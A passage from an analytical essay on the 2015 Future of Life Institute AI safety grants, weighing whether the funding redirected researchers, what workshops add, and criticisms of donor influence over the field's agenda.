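| From the effective altruism community, and likely to have gone ahead in some form | 8 |
| Rationality training | 2 |

If no project belongs to two groups, the table covers 29 of the 37 awards. The nine projects in the second row, about a quarter of the program, are the best evidence that the money changed anything. Even these nine don't show whether the grants drew researchers into safety work. A researcher who can't get money for one safety project may do a cheaper one or go back to something unrelated, and only in the second case would the grant have drawn someone in.

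The leaders of the eight projects from effective altruism, by contrast, didn't need to be persuaded to work on AI safety. The two training grants, to Salamon and Steinhardt, funded training for people who mostly didn't have a research topic yet.

Open Philanthropy also thought that its own $1,186,000 had made only a small difference. This is compatible with its 2015 view that FLI was very unlikely to have funded the additional proposals without its help. The extra money went to projects near the cutoff, and much of the wider benefit, such as getting 300 applicants to think about AI safety, would have come from Musk's $6 million anyway.

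The review put the average budget at about $60,000 a year. FLI's list is consistent with this, since the 32 research projects received about $149,000 each, enough for two and a half years at that rate. In an American computer science department, $60,000 a year pays for roughly one doctoral student, so a professor with a group of eight could put one student on the FLI project without changing what the other seven worked on.

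### Old work under a new label

Open Philanthropy worried that some grantees had relabelled work already under way. FLI had asked for research on "robust" AI, and computer scientists had long used "robust" to describe systems that cope with errors and surprises. Someone with a half-finished project on errors could therefore add a paragraph about advanced AI and apply for a grant. Some applicants also told Open Philanthropy that they weren't sure what kinds of research were eligible.

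Proposals are therefore a poor guide to what changed. *Evolution of funding for collaborative health research towards higher-level patient-oriented research* (2023) compared European and American programs and found that funding policy clearly reshaped the projects that won money but had a more moderate effect on the resulting papers. Papers are also the better test for FLI's grantees, of whom Ermon, Dietterich and Conitzer make a useful comparison.

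Ermon, whose project was on estimating probabilities, fits the worry best. Two years before the grant, Ermon, Gomes and colleagues had published *Taming the Curse of Dimensionality* (2013), on how to add something up over more possibilities than a computer could ever list. Their method imposes random conditions, each of which removes about half of the possibilities. In the simplest version, whatever is left gives an estimate of the original number:

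original number ≈ number left × 2ᵏ, where *k* is the number of conditions

If 20 random conditions each rule out about half the possibilities and three are left, there were about three million to start with. In February 2016, Zhao, Ermon and two colleagues presented *Closing the Gap Between Short and Long XORs for Model Counting*, which is about how complicated each condition has to be for the estimate to be reliable. It continued the same line of research. Conferences take months to review papers, so much of the work was probably done before FLI had paid for anything.

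Ermon did change direction in those years, but towards work that the 2015 grant was not meant to fund. In 2016, Ho and Ermon published a method for teaching machines to imitate demonstrations, and by 2019 Song and Ermon were developing one of the techniques behind modern image generators.

The proposal described the work openly, and in 2015 Open Philanthropy cited it as an example of a direction it found promising. FLI got more of a useful kind of research from someone who was already good at it, but it didn't recruit anyone new.

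With the FLI grant, Dietterich applied his existing methods to a new problem. He, Emmott and colleagues had previously worked on anomaly detection, the task of finding unusual items in a dataset. In *Systematic Construction of Anomaly Detection Benchmarks from Real Data* (2013), they built standard tests for it from ordinary datasets. In the FLI project, he used that expertise to study learning systems that encounter kinds of objects missing from their training.

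*Open Category Detection with PAC Guarantees* (Liu, Garrepalli and colleagues, 2018), with Dietterich among the authors, shows how far this had got by the end of the grant period. The team assumed that engineers have one set of data containing only familiar objects, and another, unlabelled, in which a known share α of the objects are new. A program gives each object a score for oddness. The engineers can then work out how many of the new objects score above some threshold without knowing which ones they are:

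share of new objects flagged = (share of mixed data flagged − (1 − α) × share of familiar objects flagged) / α

Suppose a tenth of the mixed data is new, and the threshold flags 13% of the mixed data and 5% of the familiar objects. Then it catches (0.13 − 0.9 × 0.05) / 0.1, or 85%, of the new objects. If that is too few, the engineers can lower the threshold and accept more false alarms.

A year later Dan Hendrycks and Dietterich published a test of how well image-recognition systems cope with snow, fog and blur. Hendrycks went on to lead the Center for AI Safety. Dietterich's project was more than a relabelling of his earlier research, because it addressed a different question and the work continued after the money ran out. But the new question was close to what he already studied.

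Conitzer's research changed the most. It had mostly been in game theory and the mathematics of voting. *Computing the Optimal Strategy to Commit to* (Conitzer and Sandholm, 2006), for instance, is about a player who gains by announcing a strategy in advance. Under the grant, Conitzer worked with philosophers and psychologists on moral judgment. In one study, a team that included Conitzer asked people which of two imaginary patients should get a kidney (Freedman, Borg et al., 2018). The patients differed in age, drinking habits and general health. The team turned the answers into weights, which a matching program used to choose between plans that gave kidneys to the same number of people.

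The change lasted, and in 2024 Borg, Sinnott-Armstrong and Conitzer published the book *Moral AI*. But even Conitzer had started on this kind of work before the awards. In *Crowdsourcing Societal Tradeoffs*, presented in the spring of 2015, Conitzer, Brill and Freeman asked how to combine people's opinions on questions such as how much rubbish is as bad as burning a gallon of petrol. FLI's $200,000 probably helped Conitzer go further and faster in a direction that already appealed.

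Three well-known grantees can't show how common each pattern was, but their cases suggest that funded work can't be neatly divided into "relabelled" and "new". The grantee whose work changed most had begun the change before FLI announced its awards, and the one whose work changed least was still doing research that FLI had good reason to want.

### The price of a new direction

Economists have tried to measure how much money it takes to get a scientist to change subject. *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) used data from the US National Institutes of Health, which sometimes requests applications on topics it chooses. Myers looked at which scientists applied, and compared the effect of the money offered with the effect of how similar the topic was to their previous work. The model also accounted for the fact that scientists consider their likely competitors.

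Scientists' closeness to a topic had far more influence than money on whether they applied. *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), the American Economic Association's summary of the work, reports that being among the 1% of scientists closest to a topic had roughly 100 times as much effect on applying as being at the 80th percentile. So even scientists closer to the topic than most of their colleagues tended not to apply.

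According to the abstract of an earlier version, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), shifting a scientist's direction by one standard deviation, which Myers calls a qualitatively small difference, takes a four-fold increase in funds, or an extra $1 million a year. Those two figures imply a starting point of about $330,000 a year, more than five times FLI's average budget. FLI applicants also risked getting nothing. Divided among all 300 of them, the $6.70 million comes to about $22,000 each, which is probably too little to make a researcher abandon a research program.

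The comparison somewhat exaggerates how hard it is for computer scientists to change topic. A biologist who changes topic may need new equipment, new staff and new animals, while a theoretical computer scientist may need only a few months' reading. But the basic result probably carries over, and it fits the three grantees. A small grant on an unusual topic mostly attracts people already close to it.

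Myers found that targeted funding calls drew more productive scientists, which may more than make up for the cost of getting them to change topics. FLI's call drew the presidents of AAAI and IJCAI.

Small grants may also have an advantage after they are awarded. *Money, Time, and Grant Design* (2023) found in a survey experiment that researchers with smaller grants were more likely to explore new projects, while those with larger grants tended to expand existing ones. One possible reason is that a new project needs people or resources that are hard to find, such as the right postdoc, so a researcher can't sensibly spend a large sum on it right away. This suggests that FLI's tight budgets hurt research less than Open Philanthropy feared, at least for the researchers who stayed in the competition.

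*Do mission-oriented grant schemes shape the direction of science?* (Mancuso and Broström, 2026) studied the closest parallel to FLI's program, Swedish grant calls in which a foundation named the research it wanted. The study measured how closely scientists' topics matched the call, before and after, for winners, losers and similar scientists who hadn't applied. Applicants moved towards the call's topics more than non-applicants did, but losers moved about as much as winners.

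If the same happened in 2015, FLI influenced the 37 winners less through the money than through the competition, which would support Open Philanthropy's hunch that the process itself had got people thinking. But Mancuso and Broström don't claim to have ruled out that people apply for money in a field they were about to enter anyway.

A change of subject may not last, either. In *Do thematic funding instruments lead researchers in new directions?*, Madsen and Nielsen (2024) studied 10,475 British scientists, matching those who had won grants on a theme set by the funder with similar scientists who had proposed their own aims. They used citations to group each person's papers into topics, then compared the mix before, during and after the grant. The mix changed more for scientists on themed grants, but both groups tended to drift back towards their original interests when the money stopped.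 Conitzer and Dietterich are exceptions to this pattern, and the less prominent grantees may not have kept to their new subjects.

### What a meeting adds

If $60,000 a year rarely changes what a researcher works on, a workshop might do so more cheaply by introducing people who then start a project together. Nearly all conference organisers believe this, but it is hard to test because people who go to the same meeting usually have a lot in common already.

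A hurricane provided a test. In 2012 the American Political Science Association called off its annual meeting in New Orleans less than 48 hours before the start, when Hurricane Isaac was approaching. The program was already public, so Campos, Leon and McQuillin (2018), in *Lost in the Storm*, knew exactly who would have been there. They compared that year with the association's previous three meetings, and used a similar conference in the Midwest, which took place as usual every April, to allow for anything else that had changed:

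effect of cancelling = (New Orleans 2012 − same association, 2009–11) − (Midwest 2012 − Midwest 2009–11)

Each term stands for how likely a participant was to write a paper with another afterwards. The data covered 17,467 academics and about 86 million possible pairs. The team left out pairs who were already presenting together and ignored papers that came out too soon after the meeting, to avoid counting work that was nearly finished.

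The cancellation made people 16% less likely to write with another participant. The loss was in partnerships between people at different institutions. Pairs who were due to attend the cancelled meeting also published in journals ranked five places lower, on average, than pairs whose meeting took place.

This is good evidence that meetings create some collaborations, often ones that would be hard to form otherwise, and equally good evidence that most collaborations don't depend on any one meeting. The conference was far larger than a workshop, with about 3,000 presenters over four days. It was also a job market, so some of the effect may have come from job interviews that never happened.

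A smaller gathering may influence each participant more than a large one. In an experiment at Harvard Medical School, described by Campos and colleagues, Boudreau and colleagues randomly assigned researchers to rooms for a brainstorming session about a grant. Participants were 75% more likely to apply for the grant with someone from their own room than with someone from another room. An afternoon workshop for 40 people is more like one of those rooms than like a conference of thousands.

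A meeting helps most when the people there work in different places and don't know one another, so FLI had reason to prefer open workshops at AAAI or ICML to another dinner for people who had been to Puerto Rico. Wallach's decision to invite scientists who had never worked on safe AI to the Hastings Center followed the same logic. But writing a paper together doesn't have to mean changing subject, since two people who meet at a safety workshop may well write about something else.

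### Whose agenda was it?

So far, a change in what researchers study has counted as a success, but critics of AI safety ask why rich donors should decide what scientists worry about.

Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues (2024) argue in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* that overlapping groups interested in effective altruism, existential risk and the long-term future have merged into one community with its own values and ways of producing knowledge. They examine online forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. In their account, these activities reinforce one another: students join through the forums, career advice steers them towards research, the research appears on the forums, and donors pay for much of it. Members then carry the ideas into companies and governments. Their main example of a donor is Sam Bankman-Fried, whose foundation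 spent heavily on the community in 2022 before his cryptocurrency exchange went bankrupt.

Jenna Burrell and Jacob Metcalf, who edited the journal issue that carried this paper, made a broader criticism. According to Tech Policy Press' *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, they argued that the "power, wealth, and ideology" of a few industrialists appeared to limit what computer scientists could publish in their field's mainstream venues. Many of these critics want more attention on harms AI is already causing, such as discrimination and surveillance.

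FLI's program gives critics some evidence. One billionaire supplied most of the money a few days after attending a conference. The request for proposals gave priority to research that would still matter if AI became much more capable, which was a choice about which problems to worry about. Bostrom's centre and MIRI together received $1.75 million, 26% of the total. In *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, Siméon Campos and Daniel Schiff name Bostrom's institute and MIRI as the pioneers whose ideas shaped the field, and they report the criticism that the field has become a "near-monoculture".

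The people involved also came from a small circle. GiveWell disclosed that five applicants had links with Bostrom's institute, where one of GiveWell's analysts had worked. MIRI's director shared a house with two other GiveWell analysts, and a former MIRI director had become another. One applicant was a paid adviser to Open Philanthropy. GiveWell deserves credit for disclosing these ties, and outside experts reviewed the proposals, but the ties fit the kind of community that Ahmed and colleagues describe.

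But most of the money went elsewhere. Open Philanthropy saw the program as the first explicitly meant to fund mainstream academics to work on AI safety, and thought the panel had favoured neither them nor the existing safety community. Veloso's work on explanations and Michael Webb's on the economy would have fit in many departments that had no interest in superintelligence. The research priorities came from a conference attended by many professors, not from Musk. Campos and Schiff describe 2015 as the year when donors with weaker ties to MIRI's circle arrived, so the program may have made the field more varied for a time.

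FLI's opponents also took part in these meetings. Sceptics such as LeCun and Ng spoke at the symposium it sponsored in Montréal, its grantees shared a day with Walsh in Phoenix, and its bursaries helped people attend an IJCAI workshop with critics on the program. FLI's money seems to have done little to limit what people could say there.

Totschnig had a place on the IJCAI program to argue that controlling intelligent machines might be the wrong aim, which helps answer the charge that FLI censored sceptics. The charge that it set the agenda is harder to answer, because FLI still chose which questions to pay researchers to study. Totschnig had no FLI grant to develop an alternative, while several people working on control had one. Every funder makes such choices, including governments, so the complaint has most force when one donor or a few like-minded ones supply nearly all the money.

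In 2015 that was arguably true of AI safety, but the sums were small and most grantees had other sources of income. The complaint was much stronger by 2023. Open Philanthropy had by then given the field $330 million, about fifty times the 2015 grants, and Campos and Schiff write that this let it express its "strategic preferences and ideology" through many channels. Someone whose whole career depends on one funder has more reason to please it than Dietterich had to please FLI.

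Much of that later growth also took place outside universities. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* argues that researchers worried about existential risk built their own intellectual ecosystem, and may have lost some of academia's strengths as well as its drawbacks. In this respect, the 2015 program was closer to what the critics say they want. It paid professors to raise the problem with colleagues who were free to disagree, and several of those colleagues told them they were wrong.
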